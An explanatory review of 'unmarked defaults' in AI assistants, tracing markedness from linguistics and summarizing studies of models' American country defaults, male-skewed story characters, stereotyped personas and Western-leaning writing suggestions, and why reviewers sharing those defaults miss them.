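# Unmarked defaults in AI assistants and why human reviewers miss them

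## What are unmarked defaults and what counts as a skew?

An unmarked default is something an AI assistant supplies when a prompt leaves a choice open and the person asking does not think of it as a choice. People leave a lot out of their questions, so the assistant has to choose things such as a country, the sex of a story's hero, a political emphasis or a tone of voice. Many of these defaults are harmless, and some are exactly what the person wanted. They become a problem when they lean the same way in answer after answer and reviewers would have made the same choices.

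*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models in twelve languages on 44 questions that don't name a country, such as what the emergency phone number is. One of the Spanish answers it prints is "911", which is correct in Mexico and the United States but not in Spain, where the number is 112. A reader in Mexico City has no reason to question that answer, while a reader in Madrid sees a mistake. Neither mentioned a country because people routinely leave out what they think is obvious, and each had a different country in mind.

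### Markedness, from sounds to people

Linguists have used the terms "marked" and "unmarked" for this kind of asymmetry since the 1930s. A marked expression has wording that flags it as special. "Cars" is marked because its ending signals "more than one", while "car" is unmarked and hearers supply "exactly one" for themselves. Similarly, people say "female CEO" but seldom "male CEO", because for many of them the unmarked "CEO" already brings a man to mind. The linguist Deborah Tannen describes the unmarked meaning as "what you think of when you're not thinking anything special".

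The idea comes from the study of speech sounds. German has both *d* and *t*, but only *t* occurs at the end of a syllable, so *Rad* (wheel) and *Rat* (advice) sound alike. Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a Russian linguist of the Prague school, reasoned that *d* carries an extra feature, a mark, which *t* lacks. In positions where the two sounds don't contrast, only the unmarked one occurs.

Trubetzkoy's colleague Roman Jakobson extended the notion to grammar and vocabulary in 1932, using Russian words for donkeys as an example. *Oslitsa* means a female donkey and *osël* means a donkey of either sex, but if someone asks "Is that an *oslitsa*?" and hears "No, an *osël*", the animal is male. The unmarked word names the whole category and, when the context calls for it, the half that has no special name. "Man" has long worked like this in English, meaning either humanity or its male half, while "woman"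 never stands for humanity. As a result, a story about "a CEO" who turns out to be a man can pass for a story about CEOs in general, but a story about a female CEO cannot.

Joseph Greenberg counted how often marked and unmarked forms occur. In the texts behind his 1966 study of language universals, singular nouns made up 70 to 85 percent of all nouns, and he argued that frequency explained much of what linguists had observed about marked and unmarked forms. Speakers can use a short form for what they say often, and they add material for what they say rarely. *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, by the linguist Martin Haspelmath (2006), cites English word counts in which "deep" appears 97 times per million words and "shallow" 15 times. However, frequency in text is a poor guide to how common things are in the world. Haspelmath points out that people write about dogs far more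 than about beetles, although there are many more beetles. This matters for language models because they learn from text.

Greenberg also noticed this asymmetry in how people name themselves. In Maidu, a language of California, *majdy* means both "human being" and "Maidu person", and everyone else needs a qualifier, so a white person is a *wolem majdy*. Linda Waugh's *Marked and unmarked* (1982) applied the same analysis to social pairs such as female and male, black and white, and homosexual and heterosexual. One side of each pair gets a label and attention, while the other is treated as simply human. The sociologist Wayne Brekhus, who took the idea from Waugh into sociology, illustrates it in *Marked and Unmarked* (2024) with *The Scarlet Letter*, Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel in which a woman's neighbours make her wear an "A" for adulteress, but none of them has to wear an "ML" for "marital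 loyalist".

What counts as unmarked depends on context. English speakers say "priestess" but also "male nurse", because priests are usually men and nurses are usually women. A bathing suit goes unnoticed on most beaches but stands out on a nudist beach. Researchers can therefore specify what is unmarked for a given community before they test anything. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in stories written by language models, did this for each prompt language, using the demographic default among its speakers as the unmarked origin and religion. It then tested the prediction that a model produces fewer harmful associations about such a group in the group's own language than in others.

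### Why the unmarked draws less attention

The argument that people, including scholars, overlook the unmarked comes chiefly from two sociologists. Brekhus (2005), in *Une sociologie de l'« invisibilité »*, the French version of a 1998 article, compares social life to a picture in which viewers notice the figure and ignore the background. People give the marked side of a contrast more attention than its size or frequency justifies. They also see it as more uniform than it is, because they treat its most colourful members as typical. They don't generalise about the unmarked side in this way. Brekhus notes that few people take a white serial killer as evidence about white culture; they attribute the crimes to the individual or to human nature.

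Unmarked categories are even harder to look for when they have no name. English has plenty of everyday labels for people who have very little sex or a great deal of it, but none for those in between. Brekhus argues that social scientists mostly do not look for such categories. They study riots and panics but not the ordinary behaviour that makes up most of what crowds do. Several journals cover unusual conduct, but there is no equivalent for ordinary behaviour. Many of these scholars want to dispel stereotypes, but by studying groups that are already marked, they end up emphasising the mark.

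Someone testing an AI assistant would naturally fall into the same habit. Checking how the assistant writes about Muslims, women, or Nigerians is an obvious step, but it is less obvious to check what kind of person it writes about when the prompt doesn't specify a group.

In *Taken for Granted* (2018), Eviatar Zerubavel argues that people often discover a default only when they have to qualify it. *The Words We Don't Use*, Friedman's (2018) review of the book, cites several of its examples, including "same-sex marriage," which exposes the assumption that a couple is a man and a woman, and "women's soccer," which exposes the assumption that players are men. Zerubavel also retells an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the hospital's surgeon looks at the injured son and exclaims, "I can't operate on my own son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Many of the friends and students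 Zerubavel tried the riddle on failed to solve it, though presumably they all knew that women can be surgeons.

Those failures deserve some weight, because they look more like inattention than ignorance. The rest of Zerubavel's evidence does not fully support his thesis. Andrea Macrae (2018), reviewing *Taken for Granted*, objects that he measures present-day American culture by the number of web pages Google finds for a phrase, though those pages are only in English and come from all over the world and across 25 years. Some of his comparisons are also lopsided, such as the one between "polyamory" and the rare word "monoamory", when most people would say "monogamy". More basically, page counts can show that people write "working mom" more often than "working dad", but it takes an experiment to show that a reader fails to notice this.

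### Twelve meanings of one word

The most thorough criticism of markedness came from a linguist, Haspelmath, who found twelve different senses of the word in the literature and showed that linguists often mixed them without noticing. Some linguists call a form marked when it has an extra ending, such as *-ed* in the past tense. Others mean that a sound is hard to pronounce, that a category takes more mental effort, that a construction is rare in texts, or that a situation is rare in the world.

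These senses of "unmarked" don't always pick out the same word. In Welsh, the word for "feathers" is *plu* and the word for a single feather is *pluen*, so the singular is marked by an added ending, where usually the plural would be. Textbook pairs also differ from one another. "I saw a lion" can be true of a lioness, but "I saw a king" can't be true of a queen, so calling both "lion" and "king" unmarked hides a difference between them.

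Haspelmath recommends dropping the term "markedness" and naming the specific property instead, such as being rare, longer or harder to pronounce. Many of the patterns that linguists had attributed to markedness result from frequency of use, and the rest from other concrete causes such as the mechanics of speech. For example, the Welsh word for "feathers" is shorter than the word for "feather" because people talk about feathers in the plural more often.

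In the narrow sense that is useful for AI assistants, a choice is unmarked when people leave it unsaid because they take it as normal. This sense survives the objection because it amounts to "default expectation", the term Haspelmath recommends for cases outside language, such as the nudist beach. The argument about assistants does not depend on the other eleven senses or on a theory that ties them together.

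The definition of an unmarked default needs to mention expectation because what people expect can differ from what is frequent. Haspelmath takes an example from a letter by Jakobson about Soviet policy, which shifted from presuming that citizens supported the regime to presuming that they opposed it. Such expectations can change without any change in how many citizens actually support the regime. With an assistant, there are four separate quantities: how common something is in the world, how common it is in the text the model learned from, how often the model produces it, and how strongly a given reader expects it. A default goes unnoticed when what the model usually produces matches what the reader expects, whether or not either matches the world.

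### Default, baseline and skew

A default is what a model supplies when the prompt leaves a choice open. One way to find a default is to specify that choice and see whether the output changes. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, older model from Anthropic, write love stories about a nurse. When the prompt didn't give the nurse's gender, the model tended to write about a woman in a relationship with a man. The stories changed little when the opening made the nurse female, because the model already assumed that a nurse was a woman. When the opening made the nurse male, the stories did change, and more of the couples were same-sex. Some stories that began with a nurse "and his partner" contrived to make the nurse a woman. This example covers one model and one prompt, but the method works for any detail that a prompt can either specify or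 leave open.

Image models show a pattern similar to Jakobson's donkey example. *CLIP*, a system that matches pictures with captions, is more likely to give white and male faces the plain label "person", and it tends to specify race or gender for other faces. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports this result from earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan, who explicitly interpret it as markedness.

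A default can be appropriate. If a user asks in Japanese about the national currency and the assistant answers "yen", it has used a default, and hardly anyone would want a different answer. A skew is a consistent departure of many outputs from a stated baseline, which is the distribution or standard used to measure them.

Invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 short stories about a CEO, and in 970 of them the CEO is a man. No single story is wrong. Plenty of companies have a man in charge, and a reader who receives one of the 970 has nothing to correct. Now suppose the baseline is 700 men and 300 women. Chance would move the count by about thirty either way, so 970 is well outside it. The share of men is 0.97 where the baseline gives 0.70, and the skew is the difference:

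0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27, or 27 percentage points.

We can also divide the observed number by the baseline number. Men appear about 1.4 times as often as the baseline implies (970/700) and women a tenth as often (30/300), so the skew looks mild for men but not for women. Mor-Lan and colleagues use a difference to measure how far answers lean towards the United States, and a ratio to measure how far each country is over- or under-represented among those that share a language.

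Their difference measure accounts for cases where the correct local answer is the same as the American one. A model that answers "21" when asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age might be giving the American rule, but according to their data, 21 is also the rule in Indonesia. They therefore calculate how often the correct local answers match the American ones, and count only the excess over that rate as skew.

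A single answer provides very little evidence of a skew. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the assistant follows the 70 percent baseline or has the 97 percent habit, then reads one story about a male CEO. The odds in favour of the habit rise by a factor of 0.97/0.70, or about 1.4, and the reader's confidence in it goes from 50 percent to 58 percent. A careful, fair-minded reader could be right to approve that story. The skew is a property of the thousand stories, so someone has to compare them to see it.

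The size of a skew depends on the baseline as well as on the outputs. The same 970 stories are off by 47 points if the baseline is an even split between men and women, but not at all if it is a body of text in which 97 percent of the CEOs are men. Which baseline to use is partly a question of values, and a report of a skew is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

### Where reviewers come in

Developers first train a neural network on an enormous amount of text until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. The result, called a base model, already contains the habits of that text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example requests with good replies, and they ask people to compare two or more replies to the same prompt and choose the best. The records of these choices are called preference data. Developers commonly use them to train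 a second model that predicts which reply people would prefer, and then adjust the assistant to produce more replies of that kind. Other AI models now make some of these comparisons, but people still write many of the instructions and standards those models apply.

A reviewer is anyone who judges what a model produces, including paid raters, testers who probe a model before release, users who click a thumbs-up, and recruiters who look over a shortlist that an AI system has drawn up. A reviewer and a model have a shared default when they would fill a gap in the same way.

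Preference data can miss a default even when no rater is prejudiced. If a rater compares two stories about a CEO and both CEOs are men, the choice between them carries no information about the sex of CEOs. The rater may rightly pick the livelier story, and the default remains. The rater's preference can shift the default only when the replies differ on it, and even then a rater who shares the default may find the unusual version slightly odd without being able to say why.

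Post-training can change defaults that nobody meant to change. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models and found that the tuned versions leaned more towards American answers. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The comparison shows that the change came from the tuning, but not whether the reviewers' own defaults contributed to it.

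## Which country and culture do assistants assume?

When a question doesn't name a country, assistants give American answers far more often than the language of the question justifies. The best evidence comes from LocQA, a question set that Mor-Lan and colleagues built at Google Research. Its 44 questions cover things that vary by place, such as the retirement age, the shape of a stop sign and whether drivers may turn right on a red light.

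Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into twelve languages and found the right answers for 49 locales. A locale is a country paired with one of its languages, so Switzerland counts once for French and once for German. The translators had to avoid wording that pointed to a particular country. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for "parliament" because "Knesset" would have suggested Israel. The researchers then gave the questions to the 32 models with no instructions or context. One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also judged which of the known answers each response offered as correct, and it agreed with human checkers on 92 percent of a sample of 80.

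### Scoring the American default

For each language other than English, the researchers calculate

B = P(observed) − P(expected).

The observed part is the share of questions whose responses include the American answer. For each question, the expected part is the fraction of that language's locales where the American answer is also right.

When a model is asked "What is my international telephone country code?" in Korean, the expected value is 0 because neither of the language's two locales, South Korea and North Korea, uses +1. One model replied that it depends on the location and listed +82 for Korea, +1 for the United States and Canada, and +81 for Japan. Since the list includes +1, the observed value is 1 and the question contributes 1 − 0 = 1. In Indonesian, which also has two locales, an answer of "21" to the drinking-age question contributes at most 0.5, because 21 is also correct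 in Indonesia. The researchers average the contributions over all the questions, and then over the eleven languages.

The American answer appeared in about 50 percent of responses, compared with the 26 percent expected by coincidence. The average score, which is the difference between the two, was 0.24. Scores ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, an open model, to 0.42 for xAI's Grok 4. They also varied widely by subject, averaging 0.30 for questions about the state and its institutions but only 0.05 for questions about law.

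A model can score low just by avoiding concrete answers, because it then never gives the American one. The judge found none of the known answers in 18 percent of all responses, and in 51 percent of one model's responses. Leaving those responses out changes the ranking of the models only moderately. The newest models tested included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which their developers have since replaced, so the individual scores are already dated.

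### What a reader gets to see

Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the American answers by how they entered the response.

| Type | What the response does | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives the local answer and adds the American one | The Korean list of telephone codes | 17.5% |
| Selection | Picks the American-aligned answer where several are valid | "911" as the emergency number in Spanish | 8.7% |
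| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the American one | The date of the US Constitution, for a question in French about "the constitution" | 6.5% |
| Explicit framing | Explains the local answer by contrast with the United States | A comparison with English, for a question in Spanish about verb forms | 1.4% |

Of these, only explicit framing reveals the response's starting point. A phrase such as "unlike in the US" lets a reader in Madrid see that the response treats America as the reference, and object to it. About one response in seventy contains such framing. Otherwise readers have to notice the default on their own, which is much easier in some cases than in others. Someone in Lyon will almost certainly notice that an answer describes the US Constitution, signed in 1787, instead of the French one. The Korean list may be the hardest to fault, since everything in it is correct and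 it looks thorough. The skew is visible only across many such lists, where the United States appears repeatedly.

The most common type, a list of countries, is also the mildest. Anyone who thinks such a list is a sensible reply to an open question, or at least no worse than asking which country the user means, would count only selection and erasure as problems. Together, those two types make up about 15 percent of responses.

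### Why tuned models lean further

The lists help explain why instruction-tuned models had higher American scores than their base versions. Tuned models gave more answers per question, and across the pairs of models this increase correlated strongly (0.95) with the increase in American answers. Tuning apparently taught the models to offer several options, and they tended to add the United States.

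That habit could have come from reviewers who prefer fuller replies, through preference data, or from the example replies that developers use to start the tuning. Comparing a base model with the finished assistant doesn't separate these steps. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) does so for Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. On that paper's own measure of bias, which differs from LocQA's, the biased share was 35.8 percent after training on example replies, 46.2 percent after training on preferences, and 51.5 percent after a last round of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers. Nobody chooses between replies in that last round, so reviewers' preferences can't be the direct cause of all the bias that tuning adds.

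*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) measured how far models favour some countries over others. Six of seven base models were close to neutral, but their tuned versions were not. On a scale where zero is neutral, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained mostly on Chinese text, scored −0.15 on favouring China, and the tuned version scored +2.91. This is good evidence that the favouritism comes from post-training. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't show which people are responsible, because post-training also implements the developer's policies.

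### Large countries and small ones

LocQA also shows a skew among countries that share a language. In Spanish, answers fit the United States, Spain, Mexico or Argentina more often than they would if all twenty locales were treated equally, and fit Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador less often. In French, answers favor France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Tuning reduces this skew, since a response that lists several countries is less likely to favor one of them.

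Mor-Lan and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to population. On a scale where 1 is neutral, a locale with ten times as many speakers as another scores about 0.19 higher, and population explains 41 percent of the variation. But the Democratic Republic of Congo scores low despite having one of the largest French-speaking populations in the world.

LocQA's baseline gives Honduras and Mexico equal weight, so Mexico looks over-represented. Per speaker, Honduras would have the higher score, because a tenfold difference in population changes the score so little.

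### Knowing the local answer and choosing it

A model that gives an American answer to a question in Japanese often knows the Japanese answer too. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green".

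They then tested seven models on questions with two options, such as which of two first names is more likely "here". For example, they compared English questions that began "I live in Turkey" with the same questions in Turkish with no country named. Naming the country usually raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and by 68 points for one small model in Bengali. Some of that gap could reflect poor Bengali, because the comparison changes the language as well as the context. But the gap shrank greatly when the researchers kept the local language and put a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, before the question. The models probably already had the facts, since the name of a dish could hardly have supplied them.

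*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. About 10 percent of responses suited the user's country when the models saw only a location-sensitive question, compared with 99.7 percent when the prompt stated the country. The models were at fault for assuming a Western setting, usually the United States, in most responses without telling the user. The 10 percent figure alone does not show a fault, since the models had no way of knowing where the user lived, and a test with more American users would have produced a higher figure.

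The models did better when an earlier conversation indirectly revealed the user's location, matching it 83 percent of the time. In one failure, a user who had discussed the *Dictionary of Canadian Biography* and volunteering "here" asked for the best law school "in the country", and GPT-5.4-mini suggested Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

Assistants partly infer a user's country from the language of the question. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that chatbots infer the legal system from the language of a question, and that answers to English questions are less tied to any single country. A medical test suggests a stronger American assumption in English. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) added one sentence placing the patient in the United States. Advice to go to an emergency room rose from 20 to 97 percent in Chinese and from 0 to 73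 percent in Hindi, but only from 30 to 40 percent in English, a difference that could be due to chance with 30 responses per condition. The English advice probably changed less because the model already assumed the user was in the United States. If so, a Hindi speaker in Chicago who doesn't mention their location may get advice meant for another country.

Stating the country is therefore a good but imperfect remedy for factual questions. When Mor-Lan and colleagues did so, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes were American answers. Veselovsky and colleagues found a drawback in creative writing, where stories became more alike and more stereotyped once the prompt named a country.

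### Values and advice

Researchers usually study default values with surveys, because there is no list to check them against as there is for telephone codes. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known attempt, in which Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models' answers with people's answers to international values surveys. The models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later models, naming a nationality in the prompt improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

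*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) disputes the usual explanation that models absorbed Western values from Western text. It ran the survey on models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi–Chinese project. Every model it could place on the values map fell in the half associated with self-expression. A model trained further on Arabic text did not move towards Arab values. The paper attributes the result mainly to the instrument, a set of ten survey questions in English. This is a good reason to be cautious about the map, but the Arabic evidence comes from a single small model that refused one of the ten questions. Models from different countries could also end up close together because they learned from much of the same text.

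Asking for advice is closer to how people use assistants. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users in ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same country. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points.

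The country figures don't fit a simple divide between the West and everyone else. Germany's gap (0.68) was nearly as large as India's (0.82), and in Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey answers, perhaps because the models reproduce an older image of the country. The measure is also rough, because it compares advice about arranged marriage with national attitudes to divorce, and people who ask a chatbot whether to go through with an arranged marriage may not share their country's average view.

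### Writing style

An assistant's stylistic defaults can end up in what people write themselves. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts in English, some of them with GPT-4o suggesting the next few words. When Indians wrote about their favourite food, GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and when they wrote about festivals, it was always Christmas. GPT-4o did make Indian suggestions once the text gave it an Indian context.

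Most of the Indian writers ignored those first suggestions. Christmas was the subject of 3 of 24 essays written without AI and 5 of 36 written with it, nearly the same share. The suggestions changed how people wrote more than what they wrote about. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while an essay written with suggestions used the phrase "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

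The researchers also trained a classifier to tell Indian from American authors. It was 91 percent accurate on texts written without AI and 84 percent accurate on texts written with it. For emails asking a boss for leave, which mention no festivals or dishes that could reveal the author's culture, accuracy fell from 83 percent without AI to 60 percent with it. Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse, although both shifts were small.

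A request to improve a text also leaves room for a default, because "improve" can mean different things. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) tested five small open models by asking them to make Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English "more professional". "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task". The models removed 71.5 percent of local politeness markers but 37.1 percent of local vocabulary. The comparison between the two is more reliable than either percentage, because the paper gives the overall rate for the same prompt as 53 percent by one count and 12 percent by another. Asking the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the losses by 29 percent. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that models asked only for English mostly write American English, and that asking for British English reduces this tendency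 but doesn't always eliminate it.

AI drafts can pull writers toward non-Western styles as well as Western ones. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) gave 175 Japanese and American employees AI drafts of awkward emails to a boss. The researchers chose the drafts for contrast, one direct and the other indirect and full of apologies, so the experiment measures how people respond to a style, not which style models use by default. Japanese writers used 3.7 fewer markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words with the direct draft than when they wrote alone, and Americans used 4.9 more with the apologetic draft. Drafts closer to a group's own style changed its writing very little.

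Much of that is to be expected, because people who keep most of a draft also keep its style. The more useful result is that, on average, at least 87 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, even when its style was foreign to the writer. The Americans' emails were 94 percent draft text with the apologetic version and 95 percent with the direct one. The experiment can't show whether they failed to notice that the tone was unlike their own or noticed and didn't mind.

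## Which person do assistants imagine, and which character do they adopt?

A prompt that doesn't name a country usually omits most details about people too. If a user asks for a film scene about a cook, the assistant has to decide whether the cook is a man or a woman, and often the cook's age and background. In several recent experiments with stories and scenes, models chose men more often than people's own answers would suggest. The evidence on race is more limited, but it suggests that models tend to choose White people. The assistant also has to answer in some voice. Measurements inside three models place that voice close to particular human types, such as the consultant and the reviewer, though users may not hear it as a character at all.

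### Words that set a group apart

An influential early method examines people whose group the prompt does name. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They collected 2,700 descriptions covering five ethnic groups and three genders. They treated White people and men as the unmarked groups, then looked for words that set the other groups apart. For each word, they compared its odds of appearing in the two sets of descriptions:

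log-odds ratio = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the word's share of all words in the descriptions of, for example, Asian women, and p₀ is its share in the descriptions of White people. In an invented example, "petite" makes up 20 of every 10,000 words in the first set and 1 of every 10,000 in the second, so the odds differ by a factor of about 20 and the logarithm is about 3. Rare words can produce large ratios by chance, so the method pulls each estimate towards the word's frequency in the other texts, divides by the standard error, and keeps the word only if the result exceeds 1.96. A word counts as typical of Asian women only if it passes this test against both White people and men.

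GPT-4 described the Asian women it imagined as "petite" and "delicate", the Latinas as "vibrant", and the Black women as strong and resilient. Its Middle Eastern characters wore headscarves and mentioned religion. By contrast, it described one White man as having pale skin that reddened if he wasn't careful with sunscreen.

An automatic sentiment scorer rated none of the top words as negative, so a reviewer looking for insults would have found little to reject. Cheng and colleagues note that the closest criterion in OpenAI's published rating instructions was whether a reply "denigrates a protected class". Praise for a Black woman's resilience doesn't obviously do that. The researchers could not establish whether those instructions had shaped the models they tested.

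An important limit of the method, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the researcher has to decide in advance which group is unmarked. Every prompt also included an explicit label, so the results show how a model describes groups that differ from an assumed default, but not whom it describes when the prompt has no label.

The label itself may also provoke the stereotypes. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) varied how they told five open models which group a person belonged to. Some prompts said "a Hispanic woman", others used a name such as "Ms. Garcia", and others included an interview in which the person had stated their gender and ethnicity. Names and interviews led to fewer marked words than explicit labels in all five models, and to smaller gaps between groups. Explicit labels sometimes led models to write a Hispanic person's self-description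 in a language other than English, although the whole prompt was in English. This almost never happened with names.

Names may reduce stereotyping partly because they give the model less information about the group. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris, although the researchers had chosen the surname as typical of Black Americans. In a separate test, the best-performing model matched a group's real survey answers more closely when an interview stated the group than when it gave only a name. Fewer stereotypes can therefore mean that the model did not recognize the group. Descriptions of white men also had characteristic words, including "stubble", "beer", "computer" and "honesty", so the supposedly unmarked group is stereotyped too.

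### Asking a question and asking for a scene

Researchers can find out whom a model chooses when the choice is open by asking it directly or by giving it something to write, and the two methods give different answers. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, compared them for 22 jobs and household tasks. They first surveyed 695 adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who most often does each in their country, then put the same questions to eight models. They also asked the models, without mentioning gender, to write material for videos, podcasts, films and images showing a person from one of those countries in the role.

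The models' direct answers mostly matched the survey, but their scenes contained many more men. Across the five general-purpose models, the average male share was 44 percent in direct answers and 66 percent in scenes. For "cook", it was 16 percent in direct answers and 79 percent in scenes. The scenes had a higher male share than the survey in 19 of the 22 roles. A tester who only asked one of these models who does the cooking would have missed this skew.

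The 44 percent figure comes from converting verbal answers into numbers, so that "most often men" becomes 75 percent male, not from counting people. Kazemi and colleagues therefore emphasize the direction of the change more than its exact size. When they coded answers and scenes on the same three-point scale, about three-quarters of the shift remained.

The result for cooks more plausibly comes from the models' training text than from a habit of always picking the likelier sex. Studies of film and television find about three men for every woman, and a prompt for a cooking video may lead a model to draw on text about television chefs, where the direct question leads it to text about family kitchens. A scene needs one particular cook, so always picking the likelier sex would exaggerate any majority the model assumed. That can't explain the result, because nearly all the cooks would have been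 women.

UlizaLlama3 was the only one of the eight models whose scenes shifted towards women. Its developers tuned this Swahili model on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, so the result supports the idea that training text matters.

The shift also depended on the language of the prompt. It was large in Hindi and Yoruba, clear in Swahili and absent in Hausa. When the researchers asked in English for Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian characters, it was small and statistically uncertain. An English-speaking team could therefore ask for Nigerian characters in English and miss most of the shift that Yoruba speakers see.

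Telling models "do not default to a male protagonist" did not solve the problem, and most overshot towards women. In GPT-5.1, the correlation between the scenes and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.09, so the roles with more women in the scenes were no longer the ones people associate with women.

These results do not establish that models favour men in every kind of story. Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models wrote about more women than men, and suggest that the difference comes from naming a role, a nationality and a language, and from how researchers identify a character's gender. The default also varies with the job, since the model in Rios-Sialer's experiment assumed a woman in the nurse stories.

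### Bears, pigs and bedtime stories

Talking animals make a cleaner test because a writer can't use employment statistics to decide whether a bear should be male. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal says it must go to a river, a farm, a kitchen or a store. They used seven animals and sorted the 23,800 resulting stories by the main character's pronouns, which were feminine in only 513 (2.2 percent).

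For comparison, they used 1,327 continuations by readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, who had received a nearly identical prompt set at the river. The last column below gives the masculine share of the non-neutral stories.

| Writer | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river only | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 75% |
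| Six models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 92% |
| Six models, all settings | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, all settings | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 97% |
| OLMo 3, all settings | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 78% |

The fairest comparison is in the river rows, where the models used "he" somewhat less often than people did, but "she" about a fifth as often. The human baseline is also skewed, with three masculine animals for every feminine one, and it comes from volunteers who all read the same magazine.

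Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained models to use neutral wording to counter gender bias, and they argue that this hides feminine characters. Their own figures complicate that explanation, because neutral wording and a masculine default can evidently vary separately. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often, but when it used a gendered pronoun, its balance was close to the human one. GPT-5.1 used neutral wording least and favoured "he" most heavily among the models in the table.

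A skew can also be too small to see in one story. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 63,000 bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a daughter or a son. The prompts stated the child's gender but not what the child liked. When prompts were otherwise identical, stories for sons used 8.5 percent more words from a dictionary of agency, which covers assertiveness and achievement, and 6.7 percent fewer from a dictionary of communion, which covers warmth and relationships.

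Agency words rose from about 32 to 35 per thousand, or roughly one extra agency word for every two stories. A parent who reads a single story has no second version to compare it with. Three reviewers compared 50 matched pairs on qualities such as assertiveness and warmth. Their ratings consistently agreed, but how closely the ratings matched the word counts varied from one quality to another. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance between agency and communion tilted towards agency for sons, although in one model the tilt was too small to distinguish from chance.

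### Inferring the default person from distance

Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, tried to infer a complete default person, including age, race and religion. They had GPT-4o generate 100 scenarios in which one character, Blake, replies to another, Alex. Five models wrote Blake's reply, first with no demographic details and then with labels such as "Buddhist" or "middle-aged" attached to both characters. Another program turned each reply into a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between a labelled reply with vector *a* and the unlabelled reply with vector *b* is

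d = 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|)

The distance between two replies' vectors is zero when they point the same way, and it grows as the replies' meanings diverge. Tan and Lee reasoned that if adding a label barely changes the reply, the trait is already the model's default. The labels with the shortest distances described someone middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, average-looking, politically centrist, White and atheist.

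A short distance may also mean that the label carries little information. The model may have assumed no religion for Blake, and "atheist" may give it less to write about than "Buddhist" does. "Average-looking" is an even clearer case, since it requires hardly any change. The experiment can't distinguish such labels from traits that the model already assumed.

The agreement between models is also weaker than the list suggests. "Able-bodied" came closest for the speaker in all five models, but "centrist", "average-looking" and "White" did so in only three. If each model's closest label were random, at least three of the five models would share the same label about 63 percent of the time for the three political labels and about 29 percent of the time for the five racial labels.

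Tan and Lee's data support a male default only for Alex, the person receiving the reply, although they describe the default person simply as male. For Blake, the speaker, "male" came closest to the default in two models and "female" in two. The profile may not hold for today's assistants, because four of the five models tested were small open models and the fifth was GPT-4o mini.

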